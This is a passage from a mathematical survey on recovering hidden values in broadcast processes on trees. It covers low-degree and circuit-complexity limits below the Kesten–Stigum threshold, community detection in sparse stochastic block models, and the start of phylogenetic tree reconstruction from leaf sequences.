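| Recovery under a fixed, mild amount of leaf noise | d\|λ\|² > 1 | Sufficient, but not always necessary |
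| Noisy recovery for Potts channels with λ > 0 and a growing alphabet | dλ > 1 | Yes, under Lee's assumptions |

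## How complex a rule must be below the threshold

Below the threshold, a method that recovers the root has to use the leaves' positions as well as the number of leaves with each value. One measure of how complex the method must be is how many leaves it has to consider jointly.

### The degree of a function of the leaves

The degree of a function of the leaves is the smallest k such that the function is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k leaves. The sum may have any number of terms, and each term may be any function of its leaves. The number of red leaves has degree 1, because each leaf adds 1 or 0 regardless of the others. The same goes for every other count in the census and for any weighted sum of the counts. The number of sibling pairs with matching values has degree 2, because whether a pair matches depends on both of its leaves.

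Rounding the leaf sum to a guess of the root raises the degree. For three leaves with values ±1, the majority value is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3, while the sum has degree 1. Results on low-degree functions therefore concern the correlation between the function and the root before any rounding. For two-valued symmetric signals, the squared correlation between the leaf sum and the root is (dρ)²ʰ/Var(S). Above the threshold this ratio has a positive limit, so a function of degree 1 is enough to keep the correlation from vanishing.

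In *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials*, Koehler and Mossel (2021) asked how high a polynomial's degree must be for recovery below the threshold. The question matters only for channels that still allow recovery there. For two-valued symmetric signals, no function works.

### Channels whose second eigenvalue is zero

Koehler and Mossel answered the question for channels with λ = 0. Their example is the three-valued channel described earlier. When each node has 50 children, the level-by-level rule finds the root's value on this channel with more than 99% accuracy.

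A single grandchild gives no information about the root, but two grandchildren with the same parent do. They are both 0 with probability 3/8 if the root is 0, 1/4 if it is 1 and 1/2 if it is 2. Deeper trees require more leaves. To prove this, Koehler and Mossel take any set of leaves, draw the paths from the root to them, and remove leaves that add no information about the root. If a node between the root and the leaves has only one child on these paths, that child's value is independent of its grandparent's, and nothing branches off in between. The leaves below the child therefore add no information about the root and can be removed. If any leaves remain after repeating this step as often as possible, every remaining node between the root and the leaves has at least two remaining children. The number of nodes then at least doubles with each generation from the second on, so at least 2ʰ⁻¹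 leaves remain in a tree of depth h.

Any set of fewer than 2ʰ⁻¹ leaves is therefore independent of the root, and every function of degree below 2ʰ⁻¹ has exactly zero correlation with the root. (Koehler and Mossel state the bound as 2ʰ for this channel. The example of the two grandchildren above shows that this is too high by a factor of 2, which does not affect their conclusions.) With 50 children per node and ten generations, any 511 of the roughly 10¹⁷ leaves give no information about the root. If the influence of a value takes k generations to vanish instead of two, the bound is about 2^(h/(k−1)).

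The required degree cannot be much higher than this. On a tree with more than 50 children per node, the level-by-level rule still works if it uses only 50 of each node's children, which keeps its degree to at most 50ʰ. The required degree thus grows exponentially with the depth, which makes it a power of the number of leaves N.

### Learning the rule from examples

The degree bound also limits kernel ridge regression, a standard machine learning method. The method learns from example leaf patterns with their root values, and predicts the root value of a new pattern from its similarity to each example. With the most common kernel, two patterns that differ at n leaves have similarity exp(−n/σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls as n grows. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. The method chooses the weights to fit the examples, with a penalty that keeps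 the fitted function small in a certain norm.

For channels with λ = 0, Koehler and Mossel prove that this method needs at least about exp(Nᵃ) examples, where a > 0 depends on the channel and on d. With fewer examples, the correlation between its predictions and the root is at most of order 1/√N, even with the best choice of bandwidth and penalty.

The proof treats small and large bandwidths separately. If σ is small, a new pattern is dissimilar to every example, so the prediction is close to zero. If σ is large, only a function with a very large norm can have a substantial high-degree part. A function with a smaller norm can fit the examples, because the values at a few widely separated leaves are enough to tell the examples apart. The penalty therefore favours a low-degree fit, which is uncorrelated with the root.

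Koehler and Mossel also ran a simulation with ten children per node, three generations and 2,000 examples. Each child kept its parent's value with probability λ and otherwise followed the three-valued channel, making λ the second eigenvalue. Kernel regression did no better than a constant prediction until λ reached about 0.1, while the level-by-level rule predicted the root at every λ they tried. The Kesten–Stigum threshold for ten children is λ = 0.316, so the regression started working far below that value. Koehler and Mossel suggest that the tree's shallowness may explain this.

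### Every channel below the threshold

The trimming argument requires exact independence, which fails whenever λ ≠ 0. Huang and Mossel (2024) proved the first bound for general channels in *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees*. They showed that when dλ² < 1, functions of degree up to a constant times h, which is of order log N, have vanishing correlation with the root. In 2025, they raised the degree bound from order log N to a power of N.

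The 2025 theorem applies to trees of depth h in which every node has at most R·dᵏ descendants k generations below it, for every k. On the regular tree, R = 1. The transition matrix must be ergodic, the condition that the census theorem also requires. The root follows the channel's long-run distribution. If dλ² < 1, there is a constant c > 0, depending only on the transition matrix and d, such that every function f of the leaves with degree at most exp(ch/(1 + log R)) satisfies

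Var(E[f | root]) ≤ e^(−ch) Var(f).

The left side is the part of f's variance that the root's value accounts for, so the correlation between f and any function of the root is at most e^(−ch/2). On the regular tree, the theorem covers degrees up to e^(ch) = N^(c/ln d). It does not give a numerical value for c or cover the case dλ² = 1.

The threshold appears in the proof at degree 1. Let f be a sum of mean-zero terms, one for each of the dʰ leaves. Each leaf is h generations from the root, so the root accounts for at most about λ²ʰ of each term's variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root's contribution to the variance of f is at most dʰ times the sum of its contributions to the terms' variances. It is therefore at most about (dλ²)ʰ times the sum of the terms' variances.

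This bound is useful only if the terms do not largely cancel, because cancellation would make the variance of f much smaller than that sum. The correlations between the terms add up to at most a geometric series in dλ², like the one in the variance of the leaf sum. The series converges below the threshold, but its sum can still be too large to rule out cancellation directly, so Huang and Mossel need further adjustments.

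The proof handles higher degrees by repeatedly doubling the degree. Let h_K be a height above which a node's value has an exponentially small effect on all functions of the leaves below it with degree up to 2ᴷ. Huang and Mossel show that h_K grows by at most a constant C when K increases by 1. The lower half of a tree of depth h therefore allows about h/(2C) doublings, which bring the degree to 2^(h/(2C)), a power of N. The upper half then makes the root's effect on functions of this degree exponentially small.

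Each doubling step splits a function of degree 2ᴷ⁺¹ into pieces, one for each node somewhat above height h_K. In the simplest case, a piece is a sum of products of two functions of degree up to 2ᴷ, each depending on the leaves below a different child of the node. If each child's value has little effect on functions of that degree, the two values together have little effect on the product. Pieces for distant nodes are almost uncorrelated, so their variances can be added much as for degree 1.

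The 2024 proof followed a similar plan, but the piece for a node could depend only on the leaves below that node. This works well for a product over all the leaves of a subtree, which splits into d similar products at each generation, but badly for a product of one leaf and K others that branch off its path to the root one generation after another. Each split then removes only one leaf, so the product takes about K steps. Since the number of available steps is proportional to h, the proof could only handle degrees up to order h. In the 2025 proof, a piece can also depend on leaves elsewhere in the tree, as long as its degree in each of the other branches is low.

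### A fast algorithm of high degree

Belief propagation recovers the root in time proportional to N whenever recovery is possible. High polynomial degree therefore doesn't prevent fast computation on trees, although researchers often treat it as an obstacle in other statistical problems.

Wein explains the reasoning in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025). A polynomial of degree D in n variables has up to about nᴰ terms, so evaluating it term by term can take about nᴰ steps. The working hypothesis is that if all polynomials of degree about log n fail at a statistical task, so do all polynomial-time algorithms. Polynomials of this degree can approximate many standard methods, including most that use the leading eigenvectors of a matrix.

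The hypothesis agrees with the best known algorithms for many problems. One is to find k nodes that are all linked to each other, hidden in a random network of n nodes where every other pair is linked with probability ½. Exhaustive search succeeds once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n. Known fast algorithms need k to be of order √n, and low-degree functions fail when k is much smaller than √n.

For trees, the hypothesis would imply that recovering the root below the threshold takes time exponential in a power of N. Belief propagation avoids this because it applies h simple steps in sequence, each of which multiplies the degree. Recursive majority on a tree with three children per node and ten generations, for example, takes 29,524 votes among three values. Each generation of votes triples the degree, so the final result has degree 59,049, the number of leaves. The rule would be enormous if written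 out as a sum of terms, but using it doesn't require writing it out.

Samuel Hopkins turned the hypothesis into a precise conjecture in 2018, and Wein points out that trees fall outside its scope. It concerns deciding whether data contain a hidden structure or consist of independent noise, and it requires that relabelling the underlying objects leave the data's distribution unchanged. On a tree, the task is to estimate a hidden value, and the positions of the leaves matter. Wein adds that the low-degree threshold still seems to have some meaning for trees, because the Kesten–Stigum threshold is also the limit for other measures of complexity, including robust reconstruction.

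Koehler and Mossel explain that noise affects this problem differently from the best-known example of a fast algorithm that beats low-degree functions. In that example, the data are linear equations modulo 2 and the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, which fails once a small fraction of the equations are wrong. Researchers believe that the noisy version of that problem is hard where low-degree functions fail. On trees with λ = 0, the level-by-level rule tolerates a small fraction of wrong leaves and fails only when the noise is heavy. Low-degree functions fail even when the leaves are exact, so their limit matches the limit for any method under heavy noise. This match holds for a fixed channel, but with the growing alphabets that Lee studies, noisy recovery remains possible below the threshold.

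*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproves Hopkins's conjecture within its own scope, using random networks with a hidden algebraic structure. In these networks, any set of up to order (log n)² links is distributed exactly like independent coin tosses, so functions of that degree cannot detect the structure. A test based on the rank of a matrix nevertheless detects it in time proportional to the size of the data, even after a small fixed fraction of the links is redrawn at random. Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture needs an additional condition.

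Low-degree bounds can still be good evidence for some problems. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) proves a bound of degree nᶜ for networks with hidden communities, where researchers expect the threshold to limit fast algorithms.

### Networks with too few layers

Belief propagation is fast, but it needs many successive steps. Huang and Mossel describe it as a neural network with one layer per generation and a number of parameters proportional to N. Their theorem shows that some shallower networks fail, which connects it to a learning model that Mossel proposed in 2016 to explain why depth is needed.

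Suppose each unit of a network applies a polynomial of degree at most k to a weighted sum of its inputs. Each layer then multiplies the degree by at most k, so the output of L layers has degree at most kᴸ. On the regular tree, this output has vanishing correlation with the root if kᴸ is at most e^(ch). A network of any width therefore needs more than ch/ln k layers, a constant times log N, to achieve non-vanishing correlation.

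For the three-valued channel with λ = 0, the trimming argument shows that a network of quadratic units (k = 2) with fewer than h − 1 layers has zero correlation with the root. Belief propagation uses h layers.

The argument does not cover the units most common in practice. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and a majority gate outputs the more common value among its inputs. Neither is a polynomial of bounded degree. A single majority gate connected to all N leaves has degree N when N is odd, so a network with very few layers can exceed any degree bound. The argument therefore leaves open whether shallow networks of such units can recover the root below the threshold. Huang and Mossel call depth bounds for these networks notoriously difficult to prove, and offer the low-degree result only as a reason to conjecture that depth is necessary.

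Limited memory is a disadvantage even above the threshold. Koehler and Mossel cite a 2019 result on message passing in which each message takes one of a fixed number of values. For two-valued symmetric signals, such methods stop working at a lower flip rate than the leaf sum does.

### Circuits of logical gates

There is a partial answer for majority gates. In *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2019) studied which circuits can infer the root. They considered three classes of circuits, all with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of inputs.

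| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Constant | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | Constant | Weighted votes with any number of inputs |
| NC¹ | Proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs | AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT |

NC¹ contains TC⁰, which contains AC⁰. A problem is NC¹-complete if it is in NC¹ and a TC⁰ circuit for it would give TC⁰ circuits for every problem in NC¹. The hardness results below therefore assume that NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰.

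For two-valued symmetric signals, NC¹ circuits can match belief propagation, since the depth of the tree is proportional to log N. For any ρ between 0 and 1, the advantage of AC⁰ circuits over chance shrinks at least as fast as some negative power of N. AC⁰ circuits can, however, generate the leaves, because each leaf depends on only h + 1 random choices, one at the root and one on each edge between the root and the leaf, and a constant-depth circuit can list all the combinations. If ρ is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, the circuit reproduces the distribution of the leaves exactly.

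Above the threshold, a single majority gate beats chance, and a slightly larger TC⁰ circuit matches the accuracy of belief propagation. The circuit takes a generation near the root with at most log₂ N nodes and estimates each node by a majority vote among the leaves below it. It then looks up the best guess for the root given these estimates in a table with at most N rows. On a binary tree with about a million leaves, it estimates the 16 nodes four generations below the root, and the table has 65,536 rows.

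Moitra and colleagues proved that this circuit is as accurate as belief propagation in the limit if dρ² exceeds some constant. They noted that the result would extend to every dρ² > 1 if belief propagation were as accurate there with noisy leaves as with noiseless ones. Yu and Polyanskiy's uniqueness theorem has since established that condition.

These circuits work for typical leaf patterns. Moitra and colleagues show that finding the more likely root value for every possible pattern can be NC¹-complete even far above the threshold, with six children per node and ρ = 0.9. Their proof turns nodes into logic gates. Two of a node's branches represent one input, two represent another, and the last two have leaves that are all +1 for an OR gate or all −1 for an AND gate. The broadcast process rarely produces such patterns.

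### A channel that hides a long product

Typical patterns can also be hard below the threshold. Moitra and colleagues constructed a channel with 16 values, λ = 0 and 60,000 children per node. An NC¹ circuit finds the root's value with probability at least 99.9%, and even beating chance is NC¹-complete. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no constant-depth circuit with polynomially many majority gates can beat chance.

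The construction is easier to follow in a version with 3,600 values. Each node holds a pair (σ, τ) of even permutations of five objects. There are 60 such permutations, which gives 60 × 60 pairs. The product of two permutations is the result of performing them in succession. A child selects its parent's σ with probability 2/3 or τ with probability 1/3. It then draws a random even permutation b and stores (b, b⁻¹σ) or (b, b⁻¹τ), whose product is the selected permutation.

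Each half of the child's pair is uniformly random on its own, and a grandchild's pair depends on only one half, so the grandchild is independent of its grandparent. But multiplying the two halves of a child's pair reveals which permutation the child selected. Among 60,000 children, the most common product is almost certainly σ, and the next most common is τ if the two differ. An observer can therefore work up the tree level by level, and this remains reliable when a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

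The hardness follows from a theorem of David Barrington, which implies that computing the product of a long sequence of these permutations is NC¹-complete. Moitra and colleagues encode such a product at the root. They start with 2ʰ⁺¹ permutations, and the root's pair consists of the products of the first and second halves of the sequence. Each child receives one of these halves, split in the middle with a random permutation and its inverse inserted at the cut. After h generations, each leaf depends on only two permutations from the original sequence and a few random factors.

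A shallow circuit can therefore compute all the leaf values without multiplying the long sequence. If another shallow circuit could predict the root from these leaves better than chance, the two together would predict the product better than chance. Repeating the calculation with fresh random factors would make the answer reliable, so TC⁰ would equal NC¹. To reduce the number of values to 16, Moitra and colleagues keep only the cycle type of each permutation, which is the list of its cycle lengths. The even permutations of five objects have four cycle types, so there are 16 pairs of cycle types.

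Neither the degree bound nor the circuit result implies the other. Huang and Mossel's degree bound holds without unproved assumptions for every ergodic channel below the threshold, but it does not apply to majority gates. The circuit result does, but only for this channel and assuming that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Moitra and colleagues conjecture that beating chance is NC¹-complete wherever it is possible below the threshold.

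## Finding communities in sparse networks

An observer of a social network may know who is linked to whom, but not which community each person belongs to. The stochastic block model is the standard test case for recovering the communities from the links alone. The Kesten–Stigum threshold reappears in this model, even though the network is not a tree and no labels are visible.

In the simplest version, each of n nodes belongs to group +1 or group −1 with equal probability. Two nodes in the same group share an edge with probability a/n, and two nodes in different groups with probability b/n. A node has d = (a + b)/2 neighbours on average, and this number doesn't grow with n because a and b are fixed. Many real networks are about this sparse. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) mentions a LinkedIn dataset with seven million nodes but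 only 30 million edges.

No method can label every node correctly, because a fraction e⁻ᵈ of the nodes have no edges. Which group is called +1 also can't be determined from the edges. Finding the communities therefore means labelling at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of the nodes correctly, after swapping the two names if necessary, where ε > 0 stays fixed as n grows.

### The tree around each node

A node is connected to each of the roughly n/2 other nodes in its group with probability a/n, so its number of neighbours in that group is approximately Poisson with mean a/2. Its number of neighbours in the other group is approximately Poisson with mean b/2. Short loops are rare in such a sparse network, so the same approximation holds for the neighbours' other neighbours, and so on outwards.

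The surroundings of a node thus look like a broadcast process on a random tree with d children per node on average. A child belongs to its parent's group with probability a/(a + b), which gives the correlation ρ = (a − b)/(a + b). Multiplying d by ρ² gives (a − b)²/(2(a + b)), so the Kesten–Stigum threshold is

(a − b)² = 2(a + b).

Consider two networks with an average degree of 3. In the first, a = 5 and b = 1, so ρ = 2/3 and dρ² = 1.33, which is above the threshold. In the second, a = 4.5 and b = 1.5, so ρ = 1/2 and dρ² = 0.75, which is below it. Nodes in the second network have on average 2.25 neighbours in their own group and 0.75 in the other, yet no method can find the communities. At this average degree, edges within groups must be at least 3.73 times as likely as edges between groups for the communities to be detectable.

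### Why the communities disappear below the threshold

The 2012 paper proves impossibility by giving the observer extra information. The observer must decide whether two nodes u and v belong to the same group, and is told the true group of every node at distance R from u. If R grows slowly enough with n, the network within this distance is almost certainly a tree that does not contain v. Once the groups at distance R are known, v's group adds almost no information about u's. The observer must then recover the group of a tree's root from the groups of its leaves, which is impossible when dρ² ≤ 1. The original task is at least as hard without the extra information, so it is impossible too.

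The step that removes v needs care because missing edges also carry information. When a > b, two nodes without an edge between them are slightly more likely to belong to different groups. Each missing edge has an effect of order 1/n, but there are many missing edges. Mossel and colleagues show that these effects almost cancel, because the two groups are nearly equal in size outside the neighbourhood of u.

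They also prove that, strictly below the threshold, no test can reliably tell the network from an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge with the same probability. Cycles show where the difference becomes visible. In the block model, the number of cycles of length k is approximately Poisson with mean

(dᵏ + (dρ)ᵏ)/(2k),

compared with dᵏ/(2k) in the Erdős–Rényi graph with the same average degree. The excess, divided by the random scatter, is (dρ²)^(k/2)/√(2k). For cycles of length 20 in a large enough network, this ratio is 2.8 in the first example and 0.009 in the second. Above the threshold, longer cycles therefore reveal the communities' existence and even allow accurate estimates of a and b. Below it, short cycles still provide weak evidence. The second network has 5.1 triangles on average and its unstructured counterpart 4.5, but these counts overlap too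 much for a reliable test.

### Algorithms that reach the threshold

The threshold for networks began as a prediction from physics. In *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011) studied belief propagation on the network itself. In this algorithm, each node repeatedly sends every neighbour its current probabilities of belonging to each group, computed from its other neighbours' messages. If every message gives both groups equal probability, the messages never change and the algorithm gives no information about the groups.

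If small random errors disturb these messages, each round multiplies the mean square of the disturbances by about dρ², as with weak messages on a tree. The disturbances die out below the threshold, but above it they grow until the messages settle into a state that reflects the communities. Decelle and colleagues concluded that the communities are easy to find above the threshold and, for two groups, impossible to find below it.

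Proving that belief propagation succeeds from random initial messages is difficult, so the first proofs for dρ² > 1 used other algorithms. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2013), in *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture*, count non-backtracking walks, which never go straight back along the edge they just used. A walk's weight is a product of factors, 1 − d/n for each edge and −d/n for each missing edge, so each factor averages zero. When a > b, the total weight of long walks between two nodes is positive on average if the nodes are in the same group and negative otherwise.

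For a single pair of nodes, the spread of this total is as large as its mean. To label a node, the algorithm therefore adds up the totals for pairs made of one node at a certain distance from it and one neighbour of a fixed, well-connected node. The algorithm runs in time of order n(log n)², but Mossel and colleagues did not implement it because the proof needs such a large constant.

Massoulié (2013) independently found another proof in *Community detection thresholds and the weak Ramanujan property*. He counts the self-avoiding paths, which visit no node twice, between each pair of nodes and puts these counts in a matrix. The entries of the matrix's second eigenvector indicate the nodes' groups. When each entry is multiplied by its node's true label and suitably rescaled, the entries have the same limiting distribution as the normalised leaf sum on the random tree, with mean 1 and variance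 1/(dρ² − 1). In the first example this variance is 3, so the method mislabels many nodes, although it does better than chance overall.

Both methods use long paths because the adjacency matrix, which only records the edges, is misleading in sparse networks. A few nodes have far more neighbours than average, and they dominate its leading eigenvectors. The non-backtracking matrix avoids this problem. Its rows and columns stand for directed edges, and an entry is 1 if one edge continues another without turning back. For two groups, it has one eigenvalue near d and, when dρ > √d, a second near dρ, outside the circle of radius about √d that contains the rest. For positive ρ, this condition is the same as dρ² > 1. In the first example dρ = 2, which is greater than √d = 1.73, but in the second dρ is only 1.5. Bordenave, Lelarge and Massoulié (2015), in *Non-backtracking spectrum of random graphs*,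 proved that the leading eigenvectors of this matrix can be used to find the communities anywhere above the threshold.

Above the threshold, the reconstruction problem on the Poisson tree also determines the best possible agreement with the true groups. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (2026) uses this fact.

### Detectable communities that no known fast method finds

With q equally likely groups, the average degree is d = (a + (q − 1)b)/q. Each edge of the tree around a node now acts as a Potts channel with λ = (a − b)/(qd), so the threshold dλ² = 1 becomes |a − b| = q√d.

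This contradicted expectations about a popular benchmark with four groups and an average degree of 16. Researchers had assumed that an algorithm should succeed on large networks once a node had more than four neighbours in its own group, the number expected without communities. Under the formula of Decelle and colleagues, the node needs more than seven.

Abbe and Sandon proved in *Detection in the stochastic block model with multiple clusters* (2015) that an efficient algorithm can find communities above the threshold for every fixed q. Their algorithm is a simplified form of belief propagation that excludes the effects of short loops. Mossel and colleagues (2022) proved for every q that if the root of the Poisson tree is unrecoverable, no method can find the communities in the network. Results for Potts channels on trees therefore rule out finding communities below the threshold for three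 and four groups when d is large.

The converse fails, because an observer of a tree sees the leaf values and an observer of a network does not. Decelle and colleagues illustrated the difference with a network of five groups and no edges within groups, so the groups form a hidden proper colouring. They ran belief propagation starting from random messages and also from the true colours. Their calculations gave four ranges of the average degree.

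| Average degree | Belief propagation started from the true colours | Finding the colours from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.84 | Loses them | Impossible |
| 12.84 to 13.23 | Stays close to them | Impossible |
| 13.23 to 16 | Stays close to them | Possible, but predicted to take exponential time |
| Above 16 | Stays close to them | Possible in linear time |

In the second range, the true colouring belongs to one of exponentially many clusters of similar colourings, and the right cluster can't be identified from the network. At an average degree of 13.23, the condensation threshold, the cluster around the true colouring begins to outweigh all the others. An exhaustive search can then find it, but belief propagation from random messages still ends in the uninformative state until the average degree reaches 16, the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

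Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks*, proved that such a gap exists. Their search goes through all partitions of the nodes and stops at the first one with the expected numbers of edges within and between groups. The true partition passes this test, but many unrelated ones might pass too. By bounding the expected number of unrelated partitions that pass, they show that with high probability none do if

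d > 2q ln q / [(1 + (q − 1)λ) ln(1 + (q − 1)λ) + (q − 1)(1 − λ) ln(1 − λ)].

They also prove that no method works if dλ² < 2 ln(q − 1)/(q − 1). The next table evaluates both bounds.

| Network | No method works below d = | Exhaustive search works above d = | Kesten–Stigum threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden colouring, 5 colours | 11.1 | 14.4 | 16 |
| Hidden colouring, 10 colours | 39.6 | 43.7 | 81 |
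| 100 groups, λ = 0.1 | 9.3 | 55.3 | 100 |

For negative λ, where nodes tend to link to other groups, this proves that a gap exists for some networks at every q ≥ 5. For positive λ, it proves this only for q ≥ 11, although physicists predict a very narrow gap already at q = 5.

Mathematicians have also proved that, for negative λ, the communities become detectable exactly at the condensation threshold. *Charting the replica symmetric phase* (2017) shows that networks below this threshold cannot be reliably distinguished from unstructured ones, but its technique does not extend to positive λ.

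### What supports the hardness conjecture

For a fixed number of groups, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the communities below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Decelle and colleagues based this conjecture on an analogy with glasses, materials that take an extremely long time to reach their most stable state. They also predicted that the task is always either impossible, exponentially hard or solvable in linear time.

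A proof that no efficient algorithm exists seems far off, since it would also show that P does not equal NP. Checking that a partition has the right numbers of edges is easy. If P equalled NP, finding such a partition would be easy too, and where exhaustive search works, any such partition reveals something about the communities.

For low-degree functions, however, there is a proof, with degree now counting pairs of nodes instead of leaves. Chin, Mossel, Sohn and Wein show in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* that, strictly below the threshold, every function of the edges with degree up to some power of n has correlation at most of order √(q/n) with whether two given nodes share a group. Above the threshold, degree of order log n is enough for a non-vanishing correlation. The result below the threshold requires a to be at least a fixed fraction of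 b, so it does not cover hidden colourings, where a = 0.

*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses the usual correspondence between degree and running time to interpret such bounds as evidence that finding the communities takes time exponential in a power of n. Belief propagation on trees and Mao's counterexample show that this correspondence is only a heuristic, but nobody has found a comparable exception for networks with a fixed number of groups.

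*Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* extends the low-degree bound from average to worst-case errors. Shuffling the node names at random before running an algorithm makes its expected error the same for every assignment with given group sizes. No assignment is therefore especially bad for an algorithm that does well on average, and a limit on average performance also applies to the worst case. Combined with earlier results, the extended bound proves that for five or more groups there is a range below the threshold where no low-degree rule has a worst-case error noticeably below that of a rule that ignores the network. In that range, an exponential-time rule does better than ignoring the network for almost every assignment. The paper also proves that below the threshold, in the Poisson limit, counting ever longer cycles adds only a bounded amount of information about λ.

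The paper's simulations show the same gap for particular algorithms. With five groups and up to 300,000 nodes, belief propagation stayed near the true groups when it started there, while every algorithm tested that started without information about the groups did no better than chance. The simulations also reproduced the value 12.84 to within one percent. These results agree with the conjecture, but they do not rule out that an untried algorithm could succeed.

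### When the number of groups grows with the network

The conjecture concerns a fixed number of groups. Chin and colleagues let this number grow as q = n^χ, with χ between 0 and 1, while d and λ stay of constant size. If χ < ½, efficient algorithms still work above the Kesten–Stigum threshold and low-degree functions still fail below it. With more than about √n groups, an efficient algorithm can succeed below the threshold.

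Suppose a million nodes form 10,000 groups of about 100 members each, with d = 10 and λ = 0.3, so that dλ² is 0.9, just below the Kesten–Stigum threshold of 1. About 10⁵ non-backtracking walks of length five start at each node. On average, two nodes in different groups have about 0.1 such walks between them, and two nodes in the same group have about 2.5. If the walks between nodes in different groups occur independently, only about four in a million of those pairs have four or more. Selecting pairs with at least four walks would therefore give each node about four false partners, few enough for the true members of its group to stand out.

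In general, this requires a walk length k at which (dλ)ᵏ exceeds the group size n/q while dᵏ stays below n. The first condition makes walks between members of the same group common, and the second keeps accidental walks rare. A suitable k exists when

dλ^(1/χ) > 1.

In the example, the left side is 1.64. For χ < ½ this condition is stricter than dλ² > 1, so the method offers no advantage there.

Chin and colleagues proposed dλ^(1/χ) = 1 as the new threshold, but their proof that their algorithm works requires dλ^(1/χ) to exceed a constant times (log d)². *Slow Beats Fast* recovers the proposed condition with a heuristic calculation that compares signal and noise in walk counts. In *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) proved that low-degree functions fail below the new threshold at any density of edges. They also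 found efficient algorithms that work above it for some denser networks. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025) extended this to the remaining densities by counting patterns of edges more complicated than single walks.

When a network has many groups, detecting that communities exist is much easier than finding them. The expected number of triangles exceeds that of an unstructured network by (q − 1)(dλ)³/6. For positive λ, this excess grows in proportion to q, while random variation in the count grows only like √q. Counting triangles is therefore enough to detect that communities exist, both above and below the recovery threshold.

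### How many rounds of message passing help

In many applications, the observer also knows something about each node, such as a person's age or the words in a document. Graph neural networks combine this information with the edges by passing messages between neighbours, and each layer lets a node use information from one step further away. *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* (Baranwal, 2026) studies how much each additional round of message passing helps in the two-group model. It analyses a fixed rule on the limiting random tree, without training.

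For a node at distance k, let t be its average label given its own features. These features alone make the log-odds that the root belongs to group +1 equal to

ln((1 + ρᵏt)/(1 − ρᵏt)).

After ℓ rounds, the rule adds up these log-odds over all nodes within distance ℓ, and the sign of the total gives the estimate of the root's group. Generation k contains about dᵏ nodes, each with weight about ρᵏ, so it contributes a signal of order (dρ²)ᵏ and noise of order (dρ²)^(k/2). Both grow with k above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, dρ² = 1, and shrink below it.

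Below the threshold, Baranwal proves that all rounds after round ℓ together change the error rate by at most a constant times (dρ²)^((ℓ+1)/3). Under mild conditions on the features, every sufficiently late round still changes the guess with probability at least of order (dρ²)^(ℓ/2), and simulations suggest this is the true rate. In the example with dρ² = 0.75, (dρ²)^(ℓ/2) shrinks tenfold every 16 rounds, so the benefit of depth fades slowly.

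The theorem implies that, above the threshold, the error falls rapidly with depth to a floor of at most order 1/(dρ² − 1). Its constants are so large that the bound is informative only for dρ² > 17. For sparser networks, including the example with dρ² = 1.33, the evidence that more depth keeps reducing the error comes from simulations. More depth doesn't help with nodes that have no edges, which make up 5% of a network with average degree 3.

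More rounds can also make this rule less accurate, because it adds up evidence from distant nodes as if it were independent, even though nodes on the same branch share ancestors. In one example, Baranwal proves that the third round raises the error rate by at least 3.7 percentage points. Exact belief propagation accounts for the shared ancestors, so additional rounds never increase its error. In the simulations, its guesses also settle after fewer rounds.

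## Recovering an unknown tree from its leaves

So far the observer has known the tree and lacked only the values inside it. Biologists usually have DNA from living species and want to find the unknown tree that connects them. This takes far more than one value per species, but DNA supplies many. In the standard model, the broadcast process runs k times independently on the same tree, so each leaf ends up with a sequence of k values, which biologists call characters. The observer sees the sequences at the n leaves but knows neither the branching pattern nor the flip probabilities, which may differ from edge to edge. The problem is to determine how large k must be to recover the branching pattern.

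Biologists call the version with two symmetric values the Cavender–Farris–Neyman model. The values can stand for the two chemical classes of DNA letters, purines (A and G) and pyrimidines (C and T). Each ancestor splits into two lineages, so d = 2 and the threshold 2ρ² = 1 corresponds to a flip probability of about 14.6% per edge. The goal is to recover the tree without its root, because the process has the same distribution whichever node it starts from, so the root's position cannot be recovered.

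Counting gives a lower limit on the number of characters, k, that any method needs. There are (2n − 4)!/((n − 2)! 2ⁿ⁻²) possible trees for n species but only 2ⁿᵏ possible data sets, and a method can recover a tree only if at least one data set leads to it. So k must be at least 10 for a thousand species and 20 for a million, and in general it must grow at least in proportion to log n.

### Distances between species

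Correlations multiply along a path, so the negative logarithm of the correlation between two leaves is a sum over the edges between them and can serve as a distance D. Suppose the tree separates leaves a and b from leaves c and d. Then D(a,b) + D(c,d) is smaller than both D(a,c) + D(b,d) and D(a,d) + D(b,c), which are equal. We can therefore find how any four leaves pair up by comparing the three sums, and the pairings of all groups of four determine the tree.

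The observer has to estimate each correlation from k characters, with a random error of about 1/√k. On a balanced binary tree with 1,024 leaves and a 10% chance of a flip on each edge, leaves on opposite sides of the root have a correlation of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The error falls to this size at about 7,500 characters. For a tree with a million leaves, the observer needs about 57 million characters to reach the same point.

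In 1999 Erdős, Steel, Székely and Warnow avoided using most long distances by assembling the tree from small groups of close relatives. The number of characters their method needs is at most a power of n, and only a power of log n for most trees, because an ancestor in a typical random tree has a living descendant nearby. Balanced trees remain hard because their top nodes are about log₂ n generations away from every leaf.

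### Building the tree in layers

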